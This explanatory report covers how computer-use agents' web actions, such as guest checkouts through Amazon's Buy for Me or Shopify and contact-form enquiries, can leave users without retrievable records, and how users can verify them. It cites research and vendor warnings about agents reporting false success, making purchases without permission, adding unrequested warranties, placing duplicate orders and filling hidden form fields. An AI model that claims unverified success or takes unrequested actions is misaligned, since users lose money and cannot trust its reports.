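# Web actions by computer-use agents that leave no record the user can retrieve

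## What counts as a record the user can retrieve

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates websites or programs by reading the screen, clicking and typing. People give these agents errands such as booking a table or asking a few roofers for quotes, and the agent reports what it did when it finishes. A user who wants to check the report will normally open a record on the website, such as an order history or a list of bookings. Many ordinary web actions leave no such record. A guest order does not show up in any account, and a message typed into a company's contact form does not show up in the sender's mailbox.

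### How the agent works

The agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which returns one or more actions, such as a left click at certain pixel coordinates or text to type. The software carries these out in the browser and sends back a new screenshot. In the version OpenAI documents for developers, the loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of returning more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide to the same feature in its Claude models, describes the same loop. The model can also return several actions in one batch, so a whole step of a task can happen between two screenshots.

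The model's information about the website therefore comes mostly from what the screen displayed. It has no access to the shop's database or to the mailbox that receives a form's messages. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without explicitly checking the results, and OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely only on the model's final answer.

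The agent's browser can run on the user's device or on a remote computer. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* covers an extension that clicks, types and takes screenshots in the user's own copy of Chrome. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers a remote browser that keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions and uses none of the sign-ins on the user's device. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, its Gemini Spark agent can work in the local browser, with access to every site where the user is signed in, and may move to a remote browser if the user's device becomes unavailable before the task is finished.

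The browser an agent uses can affect what record the user has. An agent told to buy a certain kettle may place the order through the user's account if it works in the user's browser, but as a guest if it works in a hosted browser where nobody has signed in to that shop.

### One purchase, with and without an account

Suppose the shop is Kohl's, an American department store. If the buyer is logged in, the kettle appears in the account's order history and stays there. Kohl's tells customers that it does not include guest orders in this history and cannot add them later. To find a guest order, the buyer has to enter the order number, the billing zip code and the email address.

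Browsers and websites communicate using a protocol called HTTP. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the internet standard also known as RFC 9110, defines this protocol as "stateless". Nothing in the protocol ties a request to a person or to an earlier request, so websites have to do this themselves. After a login, the browser typically sends an identifying token with every request, and the site uses the token to find the account.

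WooCommerce is a software package for running online shops. According to *Orders* in its documentation, every order has a field for the ID of the user who owns it, with the value "0 for guests". One order in the sample data belongs to customer 26. Another, for $29.35, has a full name, postal address, email address and phone number, but its owner is customer 0. An order-history page in effect searches for all orders with the customer's own ID, so it will never show an order whose owner is 0.

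The guest order has the same fields as the account holder's order, including fields for the items, the payment method, the time, the buyer's IP address and a description of the buyer's browser. The shop can know as much about the guest as about the account holder, and the guest order lacks only the link that would let the buyer come back and view it.

A user-accessible record is a trace of an action that the user can open later without the agent's help, such as an order history or a sent folder. A service-side record is what the website's systems store about an action, whether or not the user can see it. The logged-in purchase leaves both, while the guest purchase leaves a service-side record but may not leave a user-accessible one.

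Whether an order leaves a record the user can access depends on the shop. Shopify's *Customer accounts* describes shops where anyone who already has a customer profile can see their orders by signing in with the profile's email address and a one-time code. Salesforce's *Guest Order Lookup for Unregistered Shoppers* describes a lookup page that merchants have to switch on and that requires both an order number and a code sent by email. In both cases, access depends on the email address entered at checkout. If an agent mistypes the address or uses a different one, the user may be unable to retrieve the record. This is why the definition includes the words "without the agent's help". If a record opens only with a number that the agent saw and never passed on, the user cannot retrieve it.

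### Four places where a trace can exist

An agent's actions on a website can leave traces in the agent's own log, in the service's systems, in a message or statement that reaches the user separately, or on the public web. An order history is the most convenient place to look.

The agent's log is whatever the vendor or the user's device keeps about the session. Google keeps the chats in the user's Gemini activity page, and the Chrome history lists the sites the agent visited, marked with an icon. Anthropic saves sessions from its Chrome side panel in the user's history when they run as sessions of Cowork, its agent product. The detail in such logs can vary a good deal, even within one product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product since withdrawn, said that users' chats, the agent's browsing history and its screenshots would remain until users deleted them. But the compliance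 logs that OpenAI offered to business customers included the conversations without the individual actions. A user can often open the agent's log, but it is not a user-accessible record in the sense above, because it comes from the system whose report the user wants to check.

The service-side record is what the service stores in its own systems. For a shop, this is the order table. For a contact form, it may be a database entry or only an email in the site operator's inbox. The operator decides which parts of the record a visitor can see, and visitors without an account often can't see any of it after the first page.

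An outside trace is evidence that reaches the user by a route other than the website, such as an email, a text message or a card statement. It is useful because the agent did not write it. Sometimes the user also needs it to find the service-side record. For example, Samsung's *How do I check the status of order placed as a guest?* sends customers to their confirmation email for the order number that the lookup form requires. The "thank you" page after a submission is not an outside trace, because it appears in the browser that the agent is operating. If that browser is on a vendor's computer, the user may never see the page except as a screenshot in the agent's log.

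An action that publishes something, such as a product review, leaves a trace on the public web. Anyone who knows where the page is can open it without an account, as long as the site has posted the text and not removed it.

When the user has no access to a record of an action, usually someone else holds one. A shop has a record of a guest order, for example, and a roofer has the enquiry that was sent to them. Sometimes no record exists, because the request never left the browser or because the site dropped the submission while still showing the normal confirmation. These cases look the same to the user. If a kettle is missing from the order history, it may already be on its way as a guest order, or it may never have been ordered.

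### Four questions about one action

A report such as "I've sent your request to the roofer" contains several claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others. It helps to take them apart:

1. Did the browser send the committing request?
2. Did the service accept it?
3. Did it have the effect the user wanted?
4. Did the agent do anything else?

The committing request is the message from browser to server that carries out an action, such as the one sent by a "Place order" button. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the terminal request and uses it to test agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. For each task, a person first did the job by hand and marked the request that would commit it, recording its address pattern, HTTP method and required fields. When an agent later triggered a matching request, the test software copied the contents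 and blocked the request before it reached the server. Earlier traffic, such as searches and form-filling, went through as usual. An agent could therefore take every step of a purchase without the shop receiving an order.

Some actions can't be reduced to one message. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose side effects were not all contained in a single request, such as those with a chain of irreversible steps. The idea still works well for the simple forms and checkouts that people commonly delegate.

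Platforms can refuse many of the requests an agent sends. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) includes an audit of every state-changing request in more than 5,800 recorded runs on business software. The platforms refused 31% of the attempts by an agent that worked from a command line, compared with 2% for an agent that used ready-made tools. Neither agent clicked through web pages, so these rates do not carry over to browser agents.

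Acceptance can also be provisional. Suppose an agent fills in the roofer's enquiry form and presses "Send", and the committing request leaves the browser. The server might reject the request with an error because a required field is empty. Or it might return the code "202 Accepted", which RFC 9110 defines as acceptance for processing that is not yet complete. The request "might or might not eventually be acted upon", and HTTP has no means of sending a corrected code afterwards. If a second program then rejects the enquiry, the roofer will not receive it, even though the browser sent the request and got a favourable reply. An enquiry that does arrive still fails in its purpose if it contains the wrong phone number.

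Researchers who build automatic checkers for agents make the same distinction between an attempt and its effect. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats an entry in an action log as evidence that the agent tried to make a change, and uses the stored file or database to determine whether the change persisted. It treats the agent's message that it has finished as a claim that needs other evidence. Its checker marks each requirement of a task as met, unmet or unknown. For the actions considered here, it is likely to return "unknown" often, because the stored state it would need to check is on a server that the user cannot inspect.

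The quality of an agent's work is also distinct from its result, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores the two independently. An agent that finds the right product but has no password for the login page may earn full marks for its work, even though the user still has nothing. False success is worse for the user, because the agent reports a task as done when the state of the service shows otherwise. Google lists this among the mistakes its own agent can make.

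Agents also take actions that nobody asked for. Google's list includes completing a purchase without permission and adding the wrong quantity to a cart. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a warranty when the user wanted only the product. They search each run separately for such extras because success criteria written in advance cannot cover every way a task might go wrong. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older business software, checks for them by comparing the state of the system before and after each run. A task that involves a change passes only if the intended change was made and nothing else being monitored changed.

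Checks that omit this step can miss duplicates. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, the ordinary checks look only for the requested result, so an agent that creates the right record twice still passes. A separate audit suggests that unrequested changes were rare. On tasks that called only for information, the command-line agent made a change in 9 of 465 cases and the tool-using agent in 2 of 466. According to the paper, side effects are likely to matter more on harder tasks, since each task it tested stayed within a single session and a single platform. Repeated attempts were much more common. The command-line agent sent two or more changes to the same address on 61.8% of its tasks. Many of these were retries after a refusal, but retrying a shop's guest checkout after the order had gone through would place a second order.

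Unlike ordinary users, all these researchers control the system under test or at least have a full recording of the run. The user of a live website has no snapshot from before the agent started. The user knows which site to check for a requested action, but an unrequested one could be on any site the agent visited.

### Five classes of action

Five kinds of web action commonly leave the user with no record they can retrieve. When an agent checks out as a guest, the shop stores the order without linking it to a customer. When it writes to a business or office through a contact form, no copy goes to the user's sent folder. Comments, reviews and other posts on third-party sites go to pages that somebody else controls. Messages sent through other people's platforms and accounts, such as an enquiry to a marketplace seller, leave the main copy with the platform or the account holder. Requests made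 without logging in, such as newsletter sign-ups, unsubscribe links and votes in online polls, may change only one line in a list that the user never sees.

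## Guest checkouts: orders placed without an account

In a guest order, the email address entered at checkout mostly takes the place of an account, and the shop sends the order confirmation and delivery notices to it. An agent that fills in the form chooses this address, so it largely decides what evidence of the order the buyer will have.

### An order through Amazon's "Buy for Me"

Amazon began testing Buy for Me in 2025 with some US users of its shopping app. The feature covers products that Amazon does not sell but that a brand sells on its own website. Amazon's agent, which uses the company's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, buys the product on the brand's site for the customer.

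Suppose the customer wants a vinyl sticker from a small stationery shop. As Amazon describes the process, the customer finds the sticker in the Amazon app's search results, opens its product page there and taps "Buy for Me". On an Amazon checkout page, the customer then confirms the delivery address, the taxes and shipping fees, and the payment method. The customer approves the purchase there without seeing the shop's own checkout.

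The agent then completes that checkout with the customer's name, address and payment details. Amazon says it cannot see a customer's other orders with the brand, which suggests that the agent does not sign in to any account the customer already has there. The order looks like a guest order to the shop.

Amazon tells customers that the brand will email them an order confirmation, but the shops received orders from addresses ending in buyforme.amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes the part before that ending as gibberish. Together, these accounts imply a relay address, which an intermediary creates to forward mail between two parties while hiding their real addresses. The shop would write to the relay address, and Amazon would pass the message on. *How Amazon’s Buy for Me works*, by ZonWizard, which makes software for Amazon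 sellers, also mentions a specially generated address through which the customer can contact the brand.

A relay address makes the shop's records harder for the customer to use, because a guest lookup page is likely to ask for that address and the customer may not know it. A customer who already has an account with the shop probably won't find the sticker order there either, because the account is under a different address.

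The customer can track the order in Amazon's "Buy for Me Orders" tab, under "Your Orders", but this record belongs to Amazon, whose agent placed the order. The shop has the service-side record and handles delivery, returns and customer service. If the two records list different colours for the sticker, the shop will presumably pack the one in its own record.

### What went wrong for the retailers

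In January 2026 several small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) includes accounts from five of them. Angie Chua, who owns the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, discovered the programme through a run of unusual orders from buyforme.amazon addresses. Many were for products she had run out of or no longer sold. She cancelled several and refunded the buyers.

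A confirmation email would not have protected those buyers, because a shop's system can accept an order and send the usual email before the owner notices that the product is gone. Amanda Stewart, who runs the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, received about 16 orders through Buy for Me from November onwards. She shipped some of them before she realised where they came from, and then began cancelling all of them. Of two customers who ordered in the same way, one could therefore have received a parcel and the other not.

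Other complaints were about products that did not match their listings. Amazon's app showed one of Chua's vinyl stickers with a photo of a pair of pants, which she has never sold. Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, told Bloomberg Law that she was happy at first to have the extra customers. Then people started complaining because Amazon's automatically generated listings were sometimes inaccurate.

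Amazon takes its descriptions, images and prices from the merchants' sites, refreshes them regularly and may modify them for display. The customer therefore approves Amazon's version of the listing, while the agent orders from the brand's site. The listing may also have changed by the time the customer checks it again. A screenshot taken at the time of the order would let the customer compare what they agreed to with the brand's confirmation email.

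Sammy Gorin, an artist, sells paper goods to retailers through a password-protected part of her site, where buyers have to submit tax-exemption certificates. She was still able to buy a product from this wholesale range through Buy for Me. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, they might place tax-exempt orders without knowing it, and her business could owe the tax. Their card statements would not show that the orders were tax-exempt.

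An Amazon spokesperson told Modern Retail that the company was still testing the programme, had received positive feedback and promptly removed any business that opted out by email. Amazon's launch announcement had said that brands could choose whether to participate, but these merchants had to find out about the listings before they could make that choice. Chua also ran a survey, which drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent. Brands chose whether to respond, so the responses don't measure how common the problem was.

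Amazon has since expanded Shop Direct, the wider programme that shows other shops' products in its search results. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Program* (2026) reported in March that merchants could supply their product data through three outside companies, which may reduce mismatches for those who do. According to PPC Land's *Amazon opens Shop Direct to third-party feeds*, the programme operates only in the United States and still lets merchants opt out.

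### Shopify's agent checkout

Shopify provides the software behind many small online shops, including Chua's. In 2026 it gave agents tools for shopping on these sites. In August, Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* announced the first step, which used a proposed web standard called WebMCP. A page that follows this standard gives the browser a list of actions, such as "search the catalogue" or "update the cart", which the agent calls directly instead of reading the screen and clicking. At that stage, an agent could fill a cart and take the shopper to checkout.

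On 28 September Shopify added tools for the checkout itself. McSaveney's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) notes that merchants did not have to switch anything on. Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) reports a test in which agents with these tools completed 60 out of 60 checkouts, in about 10 seconds each. Agents using ordinary browser automation completed 56 out of 60, in about 27 seconds each.

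According to Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents*, an agent can read the checkout open in the buyer's browser, fill in contact and delivery details, and place the order after the buyer confirms it. It cannot change the items at this stage or, according to McSaveney, enter a new card number. Payment goes through a card already saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's payment wallet, or else the buyer gives a billing address as a guest and personally picks the payment method. Shopify tells agent developers to show the buyer the order and its total and to get permission before placing it.

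Once the order has gone through, the agent can read the receipt on the "Thank you" page. A guest should get the order number at this point. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* includes a tool that opens the shopper's order history, but shoppers have to log in to see it.

In October Shopify released a second route, Shop MCP (Shopify, 2026). It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and an agent can use it without working in the buyer's browser. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* reported that checkout does not require the buyer to sign in. According to Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, if the buyer has not signed in to Shop, Shopify's consumer service, the agent prepares the order and the buyer reviews and pays for it on the merchant's own page. If the buyer has signed in, the agent can complete the order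 once the buyer has confirmed the total and chosen a payment method.

Unlike Buy for Me, Shop MCP lets a guest see the shop's own description of the product, correct the email address before paying, and see the confirmation page directly. Shop MCP builds on the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases by agents. The protocol's *Checkout Capability* requires the user to finalise a checkout by hand unless the system supports the signed authorisations of another standard, the Agent Payments Protocol.

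Users can also give up the approval step. Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* describes an optional setting that lets an agent pay without asking, within a weekly, monthly or total budget. Shopify treats these orders as the user's own and warns that disputes may fail. The agent tries the user's most recently used card first, then the other saved cards if that payment fails. A user who checks only the usual card could therefore miss a charge.

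These tools still depend largely on the email address. Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, the guide for agents that run on a developer's own server, requires the agent to supply the buyer's email address or phone number, depending on the shop's settings. Each update replaces the entire checkout, so an agent correcting only the street name has to send the contact details again and could mistype them. The Shop app can also track orders from any store, but only if the store sent its receipt to the email address connected to the user's Shop account.

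### What a guest buyer can check

Suppose an agent reports that it has bought a $39.99 kettle as a guest. The first thing to look for is the confirmation email, which normally gives the order number, items, total and delivery address. Because the shop's software wrote the email from the stored order, it is good evidence that the shop received the order and that the agent chose the right kettle. It does not show that the shop will send the kettle, as Chua's cancelled orders illustrate. The user should open the email themselves instead of relying on the agent's summary.

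If the shop has a lookup page, the user can enter the order number and email address to see the order's current status. This is better evidence than the confirmation email for anything that happened later, such as a cancellation. A failed lookup is harder to interpret because the order may not exist, the agent may have entered a different email address at checkout, or the user may have copied the number incorrectly.

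Many confirmation emails and "Thank you" pages also lead to an order-status page whose web address contains a long random code. Anyone with the link can usually see at least part of the order without logging in, although some shops ask for the email address again after a while. If the agent reports this link, the order number and the exact email address it entered, the user can often check the order without further help from the agent.

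The bank provides separate evidence that someone tried to pay with the card and that the issuer approved the payment. When the agent places the order, the shop normally asks the card's issuer to authorise the payment. The issuer then sets the money aside, and the user sees a pending transaction. This doesn't prove that an order exists, because the shop's fraud check might still reject it. In that case the pending transaction disappears after some days.

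A settled charge means the shop has collected the money. Many shops do this only when they ship the goods, so settlement is often a sign that the order has shipped. An order shipped in two parcels may produce two charges, and a shop that cancels after settlement has to issue a refund. If no charge appears on the first day, the shop may be waiting to ship, or the agent may have used another card.

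A card statement usually gives the merchant's name, the date and the amount. The issuer needs these to approve the payment and bill the customer, but it does not need to know which items were bought. Payment networks can transmit itemised data, but merchants use this mainly for business and government cards. The name on the statement can also be confusing, because it may be that of the merchant's parent company or a payment processor.

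If the statement shows $47.98 for the kettle, the extra $7.99 might be shipping or a warranty that the agent added without asking. The user needs the confirmation email or the shop's order page to find out which.

Unlike a lookup page, which helps only if the user already knows which shop to check, the card statement lists charges from every shop where the card was used. This gives it an advantage over the other evidence, since it may reveal a purchase that the agent never mentioned.

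A virtual card number makes this check more precise. Some banks and payment services let customers create an extra number that charges their normal account, often with a spending limit or a restriction to one merchant. If the user creates a number for the kettle order and gives it only to the agent, any charge on it almost certainly comes from that task. A charge from a second merchant would point to an unrequested purchase. A second charge from the same shop could mean a split shipment, or a duplicate order that the agent placed because it never received the server's reply to the first.

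A virtual number with no charges does not prove that the agent bought nothing. The agent may have used a card saved in the browser or chosen to pay on delivery. A spending limit may also fail to stop a purchase in Shop's pay-without-approval mode, because the agent may charge another saved card if the limited one is declined. Charges on a virtual number don't identify the items bought. The user should keep the number open until any refund arrives.

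Delivery is the best evidence that the purchase succeeded. The user can see whether the parcel contains the right kettle, and a packing slip may supply a missing order number. But the parcel may arrive too late for a free cancellation. If it never arrives, the user cannot tell why from that alone. The shop may have cancelled the order, or the agent may have entered the wrong flat number or never placed the order.

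### When the email address is wrong

One wrong letter in the email address can leave the user without most of the records of a guest order. The confirmation, status link and delivery notices go to the wrong address or bounce. The lookup page rejects the user's real address, and an account the user later opens with that address won't include the order. If the mistyped address belongs to someone else, that person receives the user's name and home address and may be able to open the order page.

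The result is much the same if the agent enters an address it controls, such as a mailbox its vendor provides for errands. The shop sends its message, but the user can read it only if the agent or the vendor passes it on. A relay address is less of a problem as long as the forwarding works, because the user receives the shop's own message, although it still passes through the vendor.

The card statement and the parcel don't depend on the email address. The user can also write to the shop with the name, delivery address, date and amount, which will often be enough for an employee to find the order. Some shops may refuse to discuss an order with someone whose email address doesn't match it, because a fraudster might make the same request.

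### Order confirmations under EU law

Article 11 of the European Union's E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, requires sellers to acknowledge a consumer's online order electronically and without undue delay, whether or not the buyer has an account. The acknowledgement counts as received when the person it is addressed to can access it.

This first duty gives a guest fairly little. The acknowledgement only has to tell the buyer that the order arrived, and many shops state in their terms that they accept an order later, for instance when they dispatch the goods. The article also does not specifically require an email, so a shop could argue that its "Thank you" page was enough, even if only the agent saw it.

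Article 11 also requires the seller to give the buyer a way to find and correct input errors before placing the order. Shops commonly do this with a review page. A buyer who sees that page could notice a mistyped email address, but doesn't get that chance if an agent clicks straight through it.

Article 8(7) of the Consumer Rights Directive, adopted in 2011, requires the trader to confirm the contract on a "durable medium" within a reasonable time after the purchase. The confirmation must arrive no later than delivery for goods, and before the service begins for services. A durable medium is one that lets consumers store information addressed to them personally, consult it later and reproduce it unchanged. Examples in the directive's recitals include paper and email.

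An ordinary web page is unlikely to qualify. In its 2012 *Content Services* judgment, which applied an earlier directive with similar requirements, the EU's Court of Justice held that it was not enough for a seller to provide the required information only through a link to its website. By the same reasoning, a confirmation page that appeared once in an agent's browser would not satisfy Article 8(7).

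The confirmation must also include details such as the main characteristics of the goods, the total price, the trader's identity and the conditions for withdrawing from the purchase, unless the trader already supplied them on a durable medium before the sale. A guest who bought the kettle is therefore entitled to a document that identifies it, which a card statement does not do. The trader bears the burden of proving that it provided the required information.

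If a shop in the EU has sent no acknowledgement after a day, the order may have failed or the email address may be wrong. A missing full contract confirmation is weaker evidence of a problem at that stage, because the shop may still have time to send it. Guests can't rely on Article 8(7) for some purchases, notably most passenger transport, such as train tickets, and anything bought from a private individual instead of a business.

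Neither directive specifies who bears the risk if the buyer's agent enters the wrong email address. The buyer could argue that a message sent to an inaccessible mailbox never arrived, and the shop could answer that it used the address on the order form. Even without an account, the buyer can cite Article 8(7) and ask the shop to resend the contract confirmation to the correct address. If the shop refuses, the buyer can make a data-protection request for the personal data in the order.

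## Contact forms: what happens after the confirmation page

Unlike a guest order, a contact form message usually leads to no card charge or parcel, so the confirmation page ("Thank you, we have received your message") is often the only evidence the sender gets.

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a quote for a new gutter through the contact form on a roofer's website. Small businesses often use ready-made tools for such forms. Contact Form 7 is a plugin for WordPress, the software behind many websites. Formspree receives submissions for sites hosted elsewhere, and Netlify Forms comes with the web host Netlify. The documentation for these three tools is detailed enough to trace a message from the form to the roofer.

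### From the form to the roofer

The agent first fills in the fields. If it enters "anna.meier" instead of "anna.maier", the form accepts the mistake because it can check only the format of an email address. The enquiry still reaches the roofer, but the quote goes to someone else or bounces. Unless the confirmation page repeats the address, the sender can catch the error only while the form is still open.

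When the agent presses "Send", the browser may check the fields first. If a required field is empty, the browser shows a warning next to it and sends no request. The server runs other checks. Contact Form 7's *DOM events*, a page for web developers, lists four outcomes of a submission that the server has processed: invalid input, suspected spam, mail sent and mail failed. In every case except "mail sent", the committing request went through but no email reached the roofer. All four outcomes would look the same in a log that recorded only the success of the request.

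The committing request can also fail visibly. A conflict between plugins can leave Contact Form 7 showing only a spinning icon. If a Netlify form's owner has deleted it, later submissions return a "404" error. An agent that looks at the page after pressing the button should notice either failure.

The spam check comes next, and tools handle it differently. Contact Form 7 checks for spam before it sends the email, and shows the sender an error if the message fails. According to Contact Form 7's FAQ, the wording is the same for suspected spam as for a broken mail server: "There was an error trying to send your message." Only the border around the text differs, orange for spam and red for mail problems. The developer uses the same wording to avoid telling spammers that the filter caught them or insulting innocent senders. An agent that reads only the page's text can report that the message failed,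 but it won't know whether to try again later or reword the message.

Netlify shows the sender a confirmation before it checks the submission for spam. Netlify (2019) announced that Akismet, a widely used spam filter, would check every submission in the background, right after Netlify created it, so that senders would not have to wait. Almost 50% of the submissions in the company's data were spam. If Akismet wrongly flags a gutter enquiry sent to a roofer, Netlify puts it in a spam list that the roofer has to open separately, and sends no notification.

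Other tools show spammers a success message on purpose. Gaurav Tiwari's *Spam Protection*, a guide to the form tool Core Forms, explains that a bot that gets an error will try again with different content, while a success message makes it move on. Verbb describes the same default in its form tool, Formie. A silent discard occurs when a site drops a submission but still shows the sender the normal confirmation page. The loss is less complete with Core Forms and Formie, because the site owner may still find the message among the spam.

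After the spam check, the tool may store the message. Contact Form 7 only emails it, so if the email gets lost, the website has no copy unless the owner has installed *Flamingo*, a storage plugin from the same developer. Formspree and Netlify do store submissions. Formspree's *Account limits* lists 30 days of history for the free plan, which allows 50 submissions a month. Netlify advises owners whose forms collect personal data to export the submissions and delete them regularly, and the deletion is permanent. The sender can't see any of these copies or find out from the website whether one exists.

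The tool then emails the owner. In Contact Form 7, a green border around "Thank you for your message. It has been sent." means the website's mail function finished without an error. The email can still disappear after that, as Contact Form 7's FAQ warns owners. Contact Form 7's *Additional settings* also describes a demo mode that skips the email but still displays the same message. A roofer who forgot to switch it off after building the site would get no enquiries through the form, and visitors would notice nothing wrong.

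Emails from hosted services can also fail to reach the site owner. Netlify sends notifications only to the customer's team members and to outside addresses whose owners have confirmed that they want them. If the roofer's web designer set up the form and the roofer ignored the confirmation request, the enquiries collect in a dashboard that perhaps nobody opens. Formspree's *I'm not receiving emails* tells owners to check the spam folder first, but adds that Microsoft Outlook 365 may quarantine Formspree's messages so that they don't appear there either.

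Enquiries sent through a contact form can go to the site owner's spam folder unnoticed for a long time. In a WordPress support thread begun by the user vipini, another site owner wrote that their form had apparently brought in no enquiries for about a year. Then they happened to open their spam folder and found one. The folder deleted its contents after 28 days, so they could not tell how many others there had been. The form tool was WPForms Lite, which a member of its support staff said does not store submissions. Anyone whose enquiry went to that folder had probably seen an ordinary confirmation.

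Finally, somebody has to read the message and answer it, and their answer may not reach the user. Netlify sends notification emails from its own address, so a reply goes back to Netlify unless the form has a field named "email". The roofer could read the enquiry, press "Reply" and write a quote that the user never receives, and the user couldn't distinguish this from a lost message.

### Honeypot fields and the silent discard

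A honeypot is a form field that people cannot see. UC Davis' *Honeypot Configuration*, a guide for the university's website editors, explains that spam programs try to fill in every field they find, so a value in the hidden field marks the submission as fake. The example in Netlify's *Spam filters* is a hidden paragraph containing a text field named "bot-field" and a label that asks humans to leave the field empty.

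If the field contains anything, Netlify rejects the submission and does not even add it to the spam list. Formspree uses a hidden field named "_gotcha". According to *Honeypot spam filtering*, Formspree's servers "silently ignore" any submission in which that field is filled in. Contact Form 7's FAQ does not mention a honeypot among its spam protections, but owners can add one with a separate plugin, *Honeypot for Contact Form 7*. The plugin stops the email and files the message in Flamingo's spam section, so an owner with Flamingo could still recover the gutter enquiry.

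This can happen without a bot. A Netlify customer, posting on the company's support forum as Joel_Rubin, was testing a form on his own site. The server returned code 200 (success) and the browser loaded the "thanks" page, but no message appeared in the verified list, the spam list or his email. A Netlify employee then sent a test message, which arrived. Rubin's own tests arrived from Safari and Chrome but not from Firefox.

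He eventually traced the problem to Firefox's autofill, which had entered a phone number in the honeypot field. He had labelled the field "Phone" so that spammers would be less likely to recognise it. Netlify later began to log these discarded submissions internally, but could not say whether it would ever show them to site owners.

A computer-use agent can also fill in a honeypot field. An agent that works only from screenshots has little reason to fill in a field it cannot see, but many agents also read the page as text. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes designs that combine screenshots with the accessibility tree, a compact description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. Whether a honeypot appears in this tree depends on how the site hides it. Formspree's example uses the styling rule "display:none", which removes the field from both the screen and the tree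 but leaves it in the page's code. If a site instead moves the field off the edge of the screen or makes it transparent, the field usually stays in the tree and looks like any other. An agent told to complete the whole form may well fill it in.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. They had nine agent set-ups complete an online survey 40 times each. The survey contained an invisible checkbox for confirming that the respondent had read the instructions. OpenAI's GPT Agent ticked it in 3% of runs, Perplexity's Comet in 15%, and the other seven set-ups in 50% to 100%.

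These rates probably don't carry over to contact forms. Confirming that you have read the instructions is natural in a survey, and an agent may be warier of a text box that asks humans to leave it empty. The tests also date from January and February 2026, and newer models may do better. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) noted that most advanced agents skip fields with suspicious styling. Still, in the experiment, several widely available agents operated a control that no human visitor could see.

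If the agent works in the user's own browser, autofill could complete a honeypot, as it did for Rubin, even if the agent never finds the field. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) examined eight agents and found 30 vulnerabilities, which included entering sensitive personal information in form fields unprompted. Such an agent might enter a phone number in a hidden "Phone" field even if the user wanted to give the roofer only an email address.

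A form may still reject a message from an agent that leaves the honeypot empty. Rilla and colleagues also ran reCAPTCHA v3, a Google service that scores each visit from 0 (likely a bot) to 1 (likely a human). The agents Browser Use and Manus scored 0.5 or lower in every run, and GPT Agent did so in 60% of its runs. A form that rejects low scores would block many of these agents' messages. Contact Form 7 then shows the sender its orange error. On Netlify forms, which use the older reCAPTCHA 2, Netlify sends visitors who fail the check back to the page with the form.

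When a site silently discards a form submission, an agent that reports "I've sent your request to the roofer" is accurately describing what it saw, and a screenshot would support its report. The value in the hidden field would appear only in the request that submitted the form, if someone had recorded that request.

### How much the confirmation page is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how far a user should trust the confirmation page. Suppose agents send 1,000 enquiries through forms like the roofer's and 900 reach the owner, so that a user with no other evidence would put the probability of delivery at 90%. The confirmation page appears for 98% of the delivered messages and 70% of the undelivered ones. Some businesses also email the sender a ticket number. Suppose this happens for 60% of the delivered messages and 1% of the undelivered ones, for instance because a system opened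 a ticket that never reached a member of staff.

| What the user has | Delivered (of 900) | Undelivered (of 100) | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation page | 882 | 70 | 93% |
| No confirmation page | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| Ticket number | 540 | 1 | 99.8% |
| No ticket number | 360 | 99 | 78% |

The last column is the share of messages in each row that were delivered. For the confirmation page, this is 882 out of 952. Seeing the page raises the probability of delivery only from 90% to about 93%, because most failures also produce the page. A ticket number raises it to 99.8%.

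The difference comes from the ratio between the two rates. The page is 1.4 times as likely after a delivery as after a failure (98% divided by 70%), while a ticket number is 60 times as likely (60% divided by 1%). By Bayes' rule, the user multiplies the starting odds by this ratio, so odds of 9 to 1 become 12.6 to 1 with the page and 540 to 1 with the ticket. If a site showed the page equally often in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and seeing the page would not change the odds of delivery.

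The same rule applies to missing evidence. In the example, a missing ticket number lowers the probability of delivery only to 78%, since 40% of delivered messages don't get one either. If the user knows that this roofer's system sends a ticket for, say, 98% of delivered messages, a missing ticket would lower the probability to about 15%. A missing confirmation page is also a stronger signal than one that appears, so an agent should report it even if nothing else looked wrong.

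The confirmation page and the automatic email may not be independent evidence, because the same program may produce both at the same moment. If it does, a user who already has the email learns almost nothing more from the page.

### What the sender can still check

Some forms have a checkbox that sends the sender a copy of the message. If the user's email address is correct, the copy gives them a record of what the agent wrote and shows that the server processed the submission, though the recipient's copy may still have gone to a spam folder. Many forms lack this option. One reason to leave it out is that a spammer could enter a stranger's address and have the site send spam there.

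Automatic replies are more common, and they can be better evidence than the page because some tools send them only after the point where they would silently discard a message. Core Forms sends no emails for a submission it considers spam. Contact Form 7 can send an automatic reply from a second email template, called Mail (2), but only if the main email went out successfully. "Successfully" means the same here as it does for the green border, so the roofer's mail provider may still have filtered the main email.

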